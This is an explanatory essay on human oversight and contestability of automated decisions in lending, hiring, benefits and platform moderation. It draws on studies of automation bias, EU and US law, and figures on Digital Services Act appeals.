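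A trial with doctors in Pakistan supports that doubt. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each used advice from a large language model to diagnose six invented patients. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the patients. Those physicians scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group whose advice was correct. This shows that trained professionals can let through many errors that they are free to reject. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

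People also pass on an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for interviews. With no advice or neutral advice from a simulated AI, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions. These professionals were about as likely to follow software that discriminated as software designed to be fair.

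Explaining the machine's answer doesn't reliably help people catch errors either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of experiments in which an explanation made people more willing to accept the answer whether or not it was correct.

A field study had a more encouraging result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff generally paid attention to the tool but were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them which scores were faulty, but they could often see that a score didn't fit the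 caller's account and the family's records.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges' overrides of a risk tool with what would have happened if the judges had followed it. About 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the tool when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% made more accurate decisions than the tool, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic details. This agrees with the research on probation officers that Huq cites, but it also suggests that some people are good at overriding and that an organisation could identify them.

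*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, which makes the second situation more common. But few of the experiments resembled an appeal, in which the person affected supplies new facts, so they are better evidence about early review than about review on request.

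There is little comparable evidence on human review within companies. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably make decisions without meaningful human involvement, often without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but such firms may have no real human review to study.

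Reviewers may also get worse with time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. Some other change at the clinics may have caused the decline. But if it came from lack of practice, a lender that automates nearly all its decisions could end up with reviewers who no longer know how to assess a loan.

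### When a reviewer helps and when she does harm

The reviewer in the discussion of Huq's argument freed 60% of the people whom software had wrongly flagged and 10% of those it had rightly flagged. She is clearly better than chance, since she frees an honest user six times as readily as a fraudster. Whether she reduces the number of errors depends on who is in her pile. Here is what she does with 1,000 flagged accounts:

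| Share of flags that are wrong | Honest users freed | Fraudsters freed | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 95 | +65 |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | −110 |
| 68% | 408 | 32 | −376 |

If she frees a share $c$ of the wrongly flagged and a share $n$ of the rightly flagged, she breaks even when the share of wrong flags is

$$e^* = \frac{n}{c+n}$$

For her the break-even point is 0.1/0.7, or one in seven. For someone who overrides at random, as most of the bail judges in effect did, $c$ equals $n$ and it is one half. The same reviewer can also become harmful as the software improves. If a company halves its detector's false positives and keeps its review desk unchanged, the desk may now cause more errors than it corrects.

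Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a wrongful suspension does harm $H$ and a freed fraudster does harm $S$, the reviewer does more good than harm when

$$c\,e\,H > n\,(1-e)\,S$$

If a wrongful suspension does nine times as much harm as freeing a fraudster, the reviewer is worth having once about 2% of the flags are wrong. If freeing a fraudster does nine times as much harm as a wrongful suspension, as might be true of someone who empties pensioners' savings accounts, she is worth having only once 60% of the flags are wrong.

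The timing of the review affects which cases the reviewer sees. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, reviewing all of them before they take effect adds 30 errors, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the reviewer looks at a case only on request, and that half the honest users ask but only a tenth of the fraudsters do. She then reviews 50 honest users and 90 fraudsters, and frees 30 of the honest users and 9 of the fraudsters, which leaves 21 fewer errors. Review on request can therefore reduce errors even when reviewing every flag would increase them. It still leaves 70 honest users suspended, including 50 who never asked. The advantage also disappears if fraudsters learn that asking is worth a try. If half of them ask, she frees 45 of them, and review again adds more errors than it corrects.

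### Deciding before seeing the score

The most obvious way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers form an opinion before they see the machine's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people. Designs that made participants think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced how often they accepted wrong advice compared with simply giving them an explanation, but participants liked these designs least.

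Thinking first also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. People become attached to their first answer, so they accept fewer of the AI's mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers. The method suits reviewers who have their own evidence, such as the call workers in Allegheny County, better than those who must predict who will repay a loan.

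The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would give employers and lenders a reason to have reviewers record their judgment before seeing the system's output. The record would count as evidence that the judgment was independent. It is also much easier to inspect later than a claim that the reviewer kept an open mind.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Reviewers would have more time for each case if software handled the clear ones and passed on the rest. This requires a measure of doubt. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a prediction with probability $p$ is

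$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits, is zero when the predicted probability $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one at $p = 0.5$. A lender that set the limit at 0.9 would refer every applicant whose estimated chance of default was between about 32% and 68% to a human reviewer.

When a prediction is uncertain, the software can either withhold it, so that the reviewer decides alone, or show it with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues think the warning is easier to defend under British discrimination law. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that appear less often in a model's data. If a lender's model makes uncertain predictions for 30% of recent immigrants but only 10% of everyone else, withholding those predictions would make immigrants three times as likely to face a slower process that depends on which loan officer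 they get. Sargeant and colleagues accept that nobody knows yet whether the warning leads to better decisions.

The best field evidence for sorting cases comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI scored each mammogram in one group and sent most to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other. The AI group also required 44% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on the images, so sorting may not explain the whole increase in detection. Hospitals can check the scores because they eventually learn who had cancer, whereas a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

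Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers also misses errors in cases the model rates as near certain. If a credit file contains somebody else's unpaid debts, the model may give the applicant a 98% chance of defaulting, and no person will review the case. Robodebt's averaging formula produced no measure of uncertainty that could have flagged a case for review. A lender that uses this method therefore still needs to let all other applicants ask for a review.

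### Testing reviewers with planted errors

People often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for hidden objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of accurate software face a similar problem because errors are rare. Airports deal with the rarity of weapons by having X-ray machines insert pictures of them into images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows who is missing things.

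A platform could test its reviewers the same way. It would take accounts that a thorough investigation had cleared, disguise them, attach a fraud flag and mix them in with the real cases. If a reviewer frees 60 out of 100 such accounts, her true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The platform must also plant accounts that it knows to be fraudulent, since a reviewer who freed every account would score 100% on the honest ones. The two results give $c$ and $n$. With an estimate of how many flags are wrong, the platform can then work out whether her reviews do any good.

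Regulators could ask for these numbers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the AI Act, ranging from checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist might include whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. The Pakistani physicians would have passed the item on training. Tests with planted errors are harder to arrange, and they work only where somebody knows the right answer, such as whether a document is forged or a person has been misidentified. They can't be used to check decisions about how long a prison sentence should be.

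### A second AI as the reviewer

Companies increasingly give the review to another AI system, as Meta has done for about half of its review requests. This doesn't satisfy a law that guarantees human intervention, though software can help the person doing the review. Whether AI review corrects errors depends mostly on how often the second system makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the platform whose detector flagged 99,500 honest users and 47,500 fraudsters has a second, equally accurate system review all of them, and suspends only those whom both systems flag. If the systems' errors were independent, the second would wrongly flag 1% of the honest users again, leaving 995 of them suspended along with 45,125 fraudsters. Honest users would fall from 68% of suspensions to about 2%. If the second system were a copy of the first and saw the same data, it would confirm every flag. If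 it repeated half of the mistakes about honest users, 49,750 of them would stay suspended and still make up 52% of the total.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Using a different supplier doesn't guarantee independence, since the research on hiring found that competing models share many errors. Giving the second system different information probably helps more. An honest user may look suspicious because she opened her account last week and logs in from a borrowed phone, and any good model given only those facts will flag her too. A second system that reads her explanation and checks her identity document might clear her. But fraudsters could manipulate that system by using AI to write explanations and forge documents.

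A cautious platform could let the second system restore accounts but not confirm suspensions, and have a person review everyone it doesn't clear. Most honest users might then be back within minutes, and the human reviewers would have fewer files to read. The platform would have to track how many fraudsters the second system let back in, but this is easier to measure for an AI reviewer than for people, because the platform can run the AI through 10,000 planted cases overnight and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

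## Contesting a decision: notice, reasons and evidence

Even a careful reviewer, human or AI, will uphold a mistaken decision if the file contains wrong facts and nothing else in it looks odd. Often only the person the file describes can tell that the facts are wrong. Contestability is the extent to which that person can show that a decision is wrong and have it changed. To do so, they need to know that a decision was made about them, roughly why, and enough about the facts behind it to prove a mistake.

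Some writers use "contestable" more broadly. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a framework that covers interfaces, technical design, legal processes and office workflows, and includes a scale with over twenty criteria. The scale may help an organisation assess itself, but someone who has just been refused a loan mainly wants to know whether she can get the decision changed.

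### A refusal based on someone else's missed payments

Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for every €1,000 of income, takes off five points for each missed payment on record, and accepts anyone who scores at least 60. Dana earns €32,000, and her record shows two missed payments:

$$2 \times 32 - 5 \times 2 = 54$$

The lender refuses her and tells her that an income of €35,000 would have been enough. This is true, since it would have brought her to exactly 60. Researchers call a statement of what would have changed the result a counterfactual explanation. Such explanations are easy to understand, and software can find them by trying small changes to the inputs, without anyone having to work out how the model produces its results.

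But Dana has never missed a payment. The lender's file on her includes somebody else's missed payments, and without them her score would be 64. She can't learn this from the explanation, so she might spend a year trying to earn another €3,000 to offset a stranger's missed payments.

The lender's advice is a form of recourse, meaning a change Dana could make to get a different decision next time. Recourse assumes the refusal is correct and helps her adapt to it, while contesting starts from the possibility that the refusal is wrong. Dana can learn something from the explanation about why the lender refused her, but not whether it should have. Human review wouldn't necessarily help either, because an employee who checks the sum will also get 54. To show the mistake, Dana needs to see the line "missed payments: 2" in her file and have somewhere to send her bank statements.

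### Due process for software

American constitutional law generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something like a welfare benefit. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automation was undermining both protections. Some state systems ended people's benefits without warning, and others sent notices that hardly explained the decision. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so it was very hard to reconstruct why someone had lost her benefits.

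Programmers also changed the rules when they turned them into code, usually without meaning to. Colorado's system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients, which federal and state law didn't allow. It also made caseworkers ask whether homeless applicants were "beggars", though no federal or state policy required the question. A claimant who disputed only the facts of her own case would never have found errors like these.

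Even a hearing might not help, because the official in charge may trust the computer too much. American courts generally disqualify a hearing officer for a personal connection to the case, but not for automation bias. Citron wanted agencies to train hearing officers about this bias and make them explain in detail how they had relied on the system. The experiments in the previous section suggest that training alone won't do much. Her proposal that every system keep an audit trail looks better, since it would produce the line Dana needs.

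Her most original point is that a court that considers only the claimant in front of it counts the whole cost of finding a flaw in a program but only a tiny part of the benefit. To decide how much procedure the government owes someone, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose that an expert would charge $50,000 to find the flaw in a program that has wrongly cost a claimant $2,000. The claimant's case alone doesn't justify the expense. But if the same flaw has cost 5,000 people $2,000 each, the expert's work comes to $10 a person and could recover $10 million. Programmers also have to fix the flaw only once, and every later case benefits at almost no extra cost.

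This is a strong argument for letting people challenge the code, though the saving depends on the agency fixing the code, which took years with Robodebt. The argument also barely applies to Dana's case, because the error in her file affects only her and costs almost nothing to correct.

Citron later applied similar ideas to private companies. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued in *The Scored Society* that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that put them in the wrong category, and that regulators should be able to test the scoring systems.

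### Types of contest procedure

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, which could apply to private companies too. Most American proposals at the time favoured audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban wanted the right in addition to such measures.

They sort contest procedures in two ways. A law can fix the details in advance, such as the notice, the deadlines and the form of a complaint, or it can just say that people may contest and leave the details to others. It can also set out the grounds on which a challenge should succeed, or provide only a process. Their four case studies illustrate the combinations:

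| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | US procedure for removing material that infringes copyright | US procedure for disputing credit card charges |
| Details left open | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

Someone disputing a charge on an American credit card has 60 days from the bill to write to the card company. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within 90. She doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime, and the law lists what counts as a billing error. The GDPR, by contrast, gives Dana a right to contest the refusal but doesn't specify what evidence the lender must show her or what would entitle her to win.

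Detailed rules are easier to use and harder to evade, but lawmakers can write them only for disputes they can foresee. A charge for goods that never arrived is much easier to define than an unfair hiring score. Lawmakers could therefore write credit-card-style rules for factual errors like the one in Dana's file and keep an open standard for everything else.

People have to know that a procedure for contesting decisions exists, whatever its type. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure, developed by Lyons and colleagues, in which telling people about a decision and telling them they can contest it are separate steps. A company that completes only the first step will probably receive few challenges, even if it makes many mistakes.

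### Which mistakes a counterfactual can reveal

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) go through the main reasons for demanding that a company revoke a decision and ask whether a counterfactual would help in each case. They require the counterfactual only to show a serious enough possibility of a mistake to justify a review, not to prove the mistake.

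Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he may need no other evidence. Often the link to discrimination is less direct. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, that supports his complaint, but he also has to show that his illness caused the bad result and doesn't matter for the work.

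A counterfactual can also show that a generally sound rule doesn't fit someone. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's software predicts that a vegan patient is likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the rule is reasonable. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often causes excess iron. The counterfactual shows him where the reasoning fails, if he knows enough medicine to notice.

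Whether a counterfactual explanation exposes wrong data is a matter of luck. The lender could have told Dana that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, and she would have spotted the error at once. It could also have told her, truthfully, that she needed an income of €32,500 and only one missed payment. The lender chooses which statement to send, and a company with something to hide can choose one that is harmless to itself. Huang and Grote point out that a much simpler way to catch such errors is to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

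Sending applicants every counterfactual isn't practical, because changes have to be checked in combination as well as one at a time. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference to the result, even if changing both would. Ten characteristics with one alternative each give 1,023 combinations to check.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) are more pessimistic in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They trained a model on 800 loan records from Germany and found that it refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't make a loan safer, so the model is presumably wrong about one of the two amounts. But it may be that it should have refused both. Telling the applicant that a larger request would have succeeded therefore exposes a fault in the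 model without showing that the refusal was a mistake. They prove similar results for two other common kinds of explanation.

The example illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often real lenders' models behave this way. The researchers deliberately let the model fit its data too closely, and it predicted only 68% of new cases correctly. Accepting everyone would have been correct in 70% of cases.

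The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and they set discrimination aside. A strange counterfactual may well justify reviewing a decision. If the complaint is that race made a difference, a counterfactual showing that it did can come close to settling the matter.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

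If Dana proves that she missed no payments, the lender can rerun its own formula and get 64. It can hardly dispute that score without questioning the formula it uses for everybody else. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore think people should be able to see the data a company used about them. They should also be able to find out what the system would have decided with different data, because correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If only one of Dana's two missed payments had been recorded by mistake, her correct score would be 59 and the lender would still refuse her.

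Sometimes the data are correct but leave out something important. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she could produce handwritten notes, earlier drafts or the essay's version history. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people contesting government decisions also be able to submit evidence that the software left out. If the legal test for a disability benefit is medical necessity, a claimant should be able to raise anything relevant to that test, even if the software doesn't use it.

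Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that a decider who considers more information makes, on average, no more errors than one who considers less. The theorem assumes that the decider weighs the new facts perfectly. A real lender has no formula for using a long hospital stay to predict whether someone will repay, and it sees only the facts that applicants choose to send. New evidence will still often help, but the applicant has to persuade somebody, and people who argue well will do better.

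### When equally good models disagree

Several models can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. It happens because building a model involves choices that the data don't determine, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers used to start training.

Suppose Dana did miss two payments. The lender could have used another formula, which takes off only one point for each missed payment but accepts people at 61. Suppose also that both formulas predict repayment equally well. The second formula gives Dana 62 and accepts her, but it refuses Emil, who earns €30,000 and has never missed a payment, because he scores 60. The original formula accepted Emil and refused Dana.

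Freiesleben and colleagues want companies to train a number of such models and tell people how much the models disagree about them. If a share $q$ of the models would accept an applicant, then for a model picked at random

$$\text{chance of a wrong decision} \ge \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

If 30% of the models would accept a loan applicant and 70% would refuse her, one group must be wrong, so the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30%. A decision is wrong here if her true chance of repaying, given the data about her, doesn't justify it, so a refusal can be right even if she would have repaid the loan.

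If refusing Dana is right, then every model that refused her is right, including the lender's, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The measure is also the same whether the lender's model is in the majority or the minority. If nine models in ten would accept her and the lender happened to use the tenth, the measure is only 10%, although her case for a reversal is very strong. It would be more useful to tell her what share of the models would have accepted her.

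Even when most of the models would refuse her, Dana can fairly complain that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model. But a lender that accepted every applicant whom at least one good model would accept would also make more bad loans. Disagreement among good models is therefore a better reason to review a decision carefully than to reverse it automatically.

### A right to test the system

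Stewart lists five ways in which contesting a decision can fail. People may not know why the decision went against them. They may know the reasons but have no evidence, or have evidence but nowhere to take it. A reviewer may have no standards to apply, or people may win but nobody corrects the record. He thinks research and regulation have concentrated on giving reasons and neglected the rest, especially evidence.

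He proposes letting the affected person choose which changes to test. She would have 30 days after a refusal to ask for access to a copy of the system, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Huang and Grote also favour repeated queries, with caseworkers to help people who don't know what to test.

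If Dana entered zero missed payments, she would see her score rise to 64 and know that it was worth finding her bank statements. But she would still need to see her data, because the test wouldn't prove that her record was wrong, and she might not think to try it unless she knew that the lender had two missed payments on file.

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, claimants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. He attributes most of this difference to selection, since lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove and weak cases may disappear before anyone rules on them. His method probably also widened the gap. In borderline cases, he counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so people with stronger claims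 were more likely to be in that group. He also did all the coding himself. We can therefore infer very little from these figures about how many more people would succeed if they had access. A better argument for access is that people with good cases shouldn't lose because the other side holds the evidence.

### What the law gives people

The GDPR lets people see and correct their data. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22, though the meaning of that phrase was unclear for years.

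The Court of Justice of the EU clarified the right to an explanation of an automated decision on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet the requirement with a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result.

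Despite that suggestion, Dana's lender would probably fall short if it mentioned only her income. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and it linked the explanation to their right to contest the decision. If the lender told Dana that it had also counted missed payments, she could ask for her file and find the two that weren't hers. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably entitles people to test a system and to learn how much equally good models differ in their predictions about them, but the ruling doesn't go that far.

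Explanations that comply with the law can still be hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision. The experts found them difficult to understand and lacking in information. The study used nine questionnaires and six interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is. But if specialists in law and AI struggled, ordinary borrowers probably would too.

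Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could help someone like Ben, in whose case an employee approved the refusal with a click. However, it doesn't entitle people to have the decision changed. It also leaves out many cases in which people lose accounts, because the high-risk list doesn't cover ordinary content moderation and expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

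The right in Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so people probably can't rely on it before then.

Colorado's right to correct personal data, which starts in January 2027, suits Dana's problem better than a right to an explanation. She could ask for her data, find the missed payments and have them removed. She would still need the lender to reconsider the loan, because correcting the record doesn't by itself reverse the refusal. The right covers factual errors, so she couldn't use it to argue that five points is too much to take off for a missed payment.

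Americans have been able to dispute errors in their credit files since the 1970s. Stewart estimates that there are about 8 million disputes a year among 200 million people, and that each costs $5–10, for a total of $40–80 million. This suggests that companies can afford to let people challenge factual errors. Challenges that need an expert or a long argument would cost far more.

### Trade secrets

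Companies often say they can't reveal more without giving away how their systems work, as SCHUFA did when it withheld the weights behind its scores. They have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a credit agency that has spent years refining a formula would lose much of its value if every refused applicant could pass the formula to a competitor.

But many challenges don't require the formula. Dana needs to see what the lender recorded about her, and the number of payments she missed isn't a trade secret. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for someone who suspects that the formula itself is unfair. In such cases, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A company therefore can't end the matter just by claiming a trade secret, but the process will often take too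 long for someone who needs a loan now.

The objection is stronger against a right to test the system. A limit of 50 queries, which Stewart says would stop people from working out where a system draws its lines, would not protect a simple formula. Dana knows that she scored 54. If she tests an income of €33,000 she gets 56, and if she tests one missed payment instead of two she gets 59, which tells her both weights. She could work out a formula that adds up 30 weighted facts with 30 queries beyond her own score. The limit protects complicated models much better. A lender with a simple formula could show people only whether an altered application would succeed, which reveals less than the score does.

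### Gaming

The other common objection is that people who understand a system will manipulate it. How much this matters depends on what they would change. If Dana learns that missed payments take five points off her score and starts paying on time, she is doing what the lender wants. If applicants learn that the lender checks their bank balance on a particular day, they can borrow money from a friend for that day, and the lender then learns little from the balance. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off can usually exploit such knowledge more easily, so openness could increase inequality.

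Fraud detection is the hardest case, because a fraudster who learns that sending 50 messages an hour leads to a suspension will send 49. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud systems on people's behalf. A simpler solution is often to tell people which fact is in doubt without revealing the threshold. If a company tells a driver that it thinks her licence is fake, she can prove that it's genuine. Telling a forger the same thing reveals little he couldn't have guessed. This works less well when the suspicion comes from a pattern of behaviour, because describing the pattern also tells fraudsters what to avoid.

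Companies could also game a right to test by programming their systems to recognise test applications and treat them more fairly than real ones, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators submit unannounced tests of their own and penalise companies whose systems treat test applications differently.

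## What happens when people appeal against online platforms

The Digital Services Act is the largest test so far of a legal right to contest decisions like these. Since February 2024, it has let people in the EU challenge a platform's decision to remove their post or suspend their account. Only small companies are exempt from the appeal duties.

### From a notice to an outside ruling

Suppose Farah sells candles through an account on a social network, and the network's software suspends it as a suspected fake. Under Article 17, the network must send her a statement of reasons telling her which facts it relied on, which rule it thinks she broke, whether it used automated means and how she can challenge the decision. The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so an honest user whom the software wrongly flags as a spammer may get no statement.

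Article 20 gives Farah at least six months to complain to the network itself, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which the network may not make by automated means alone. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, it is unclear how much a person must do for the decision not to count as fully automated. One employee might supervise a language model that decides thousands of complaints a day. This presumably matters to Meta, which already uses such models for many reviews.

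If the network rejects Farah's complaint, Article 21 lets her take it to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The network must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that lawmakers dropped binding rulings because experts feared such rulings would privatise the work of the courts. Farah can still sue, though few people would sue over a social media account.

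### What the platforms report

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that had made them. According to the European Commission, the platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million. Many of the affected posts and accounts would probably have stayed down if users had been unable to appeal.

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. They reversed 39% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, at least in part, but the rates differed enormously between services:

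| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 510,000 | 94% |
| Amazon | 430,000 | 67% |
| Snapchat | 130,000 | 12% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without saying how any of them ended.

These numbers are hard to interpret. SHEIN, an online shop, may remove listings carelessly, or its sellers may get listings back by sending missing paperwork, in which case the removals weren't mistakes. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, it gets many hopeless complaints, or it seldom admits a mistake.

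### What a reversal rate can show

A reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that a reviewer changes, and people often treat it as an error rate. But people who appeal aren't a random sample of the people a platform has acted against. Here are two made-up networks that each suspend 1,000 accounts and have reviewers who never make mistakes:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 50 | 400 |
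| Wrongly suspended users who appeal | 25 | 20 |
| Rightly suspended users who appeal | 19 | 30 |
| Reversal rate | 57% | 40% |
| Honest users still suspended | 25 | 380 |

Network B makes eight times as many mistakes as the other network but has a lower reversal rate, because its appeal form is so hard to find that only one honest user in twenty gets through it. A regulator who wanted low reversal rates would be rewarding B for making its form hard to find.

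The share of decisions that people appeal matters as much as the reversal rate. If users appeal a share $a$ of all decisions, and perfect reviewers reverse a share $r$ of those, then

$$ar \;\le\; \text{share of all decisions that are wrong} \;\le\; 1 - a(1-r)$$

If users appeal 2% of decisions and win 40% of those appeals, the true error rate could be anything from 0.8% to 98.8%. It is surely much nearer the bottom of that range, because wronged people have more reason to appeal, but we can't work out how near from the reversal rate. The share appealed in practice seems to be small. The DSA database held 3.80 billion restrictions from 180 days in 2026, compared with 45 million complaints with known outcomes in half of 2025. That is roughly 1%, though the periods differ. Most of the restrictions were on product listings, so the share for social media posts is probably higher.

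This also means Meta could be right that only about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are mistakes, even if it reverses a third of the decisions people complain about. To find the real error rate, somebody independent would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had appealed.

The platforms also judge appeals against their own decisions. A company that rejected every complaint unread would report a reversal rate of zero, so it helps to look at appeals decided by outsiders.

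### Winning by default

Very few people take their dispute to an outside body. By Maynard's count, users took 14,989 disputes to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that time, and the platforms lost 85.5% of them. Figures from one of the bodies suggest a less damning explanation for this high rate.

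Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other services. Tech Policy Press (2025) notes that it started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its own moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit. The centre asks the platform for the post or other material in dispute. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it can make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user without any examination of the case. Most of its decisions were of this kind:

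| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The platforms lost 59% of the cases the centre could examine, but 88% if we include the defaults. The figure for all the bodies, 85.5%, is probably so high because it also includes defaults.

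Even the 59% is a weaker measure of wrongful restrictions than it seems, because more than 2,100 of the nearly 3,000 examined cases came from people who wanted somebody else's post removed. The platforms lost 63% of those cases and 52% of the cases in which people complained about the removal of their own content.

Users fared much worse when they challenged suspensions. After the centre began accepting these appeals in June 2025, more than 14,000 people submitted one, and over 5,000 of the appeals were within its remit. By the end of March 2026, it had decided fewer than 150 on their merits. Meta had supplied material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. The centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could examine, but the platforms had in effect chosen those cases by sending the files, so the figure is weak evidence of how many suspensions are wrong.

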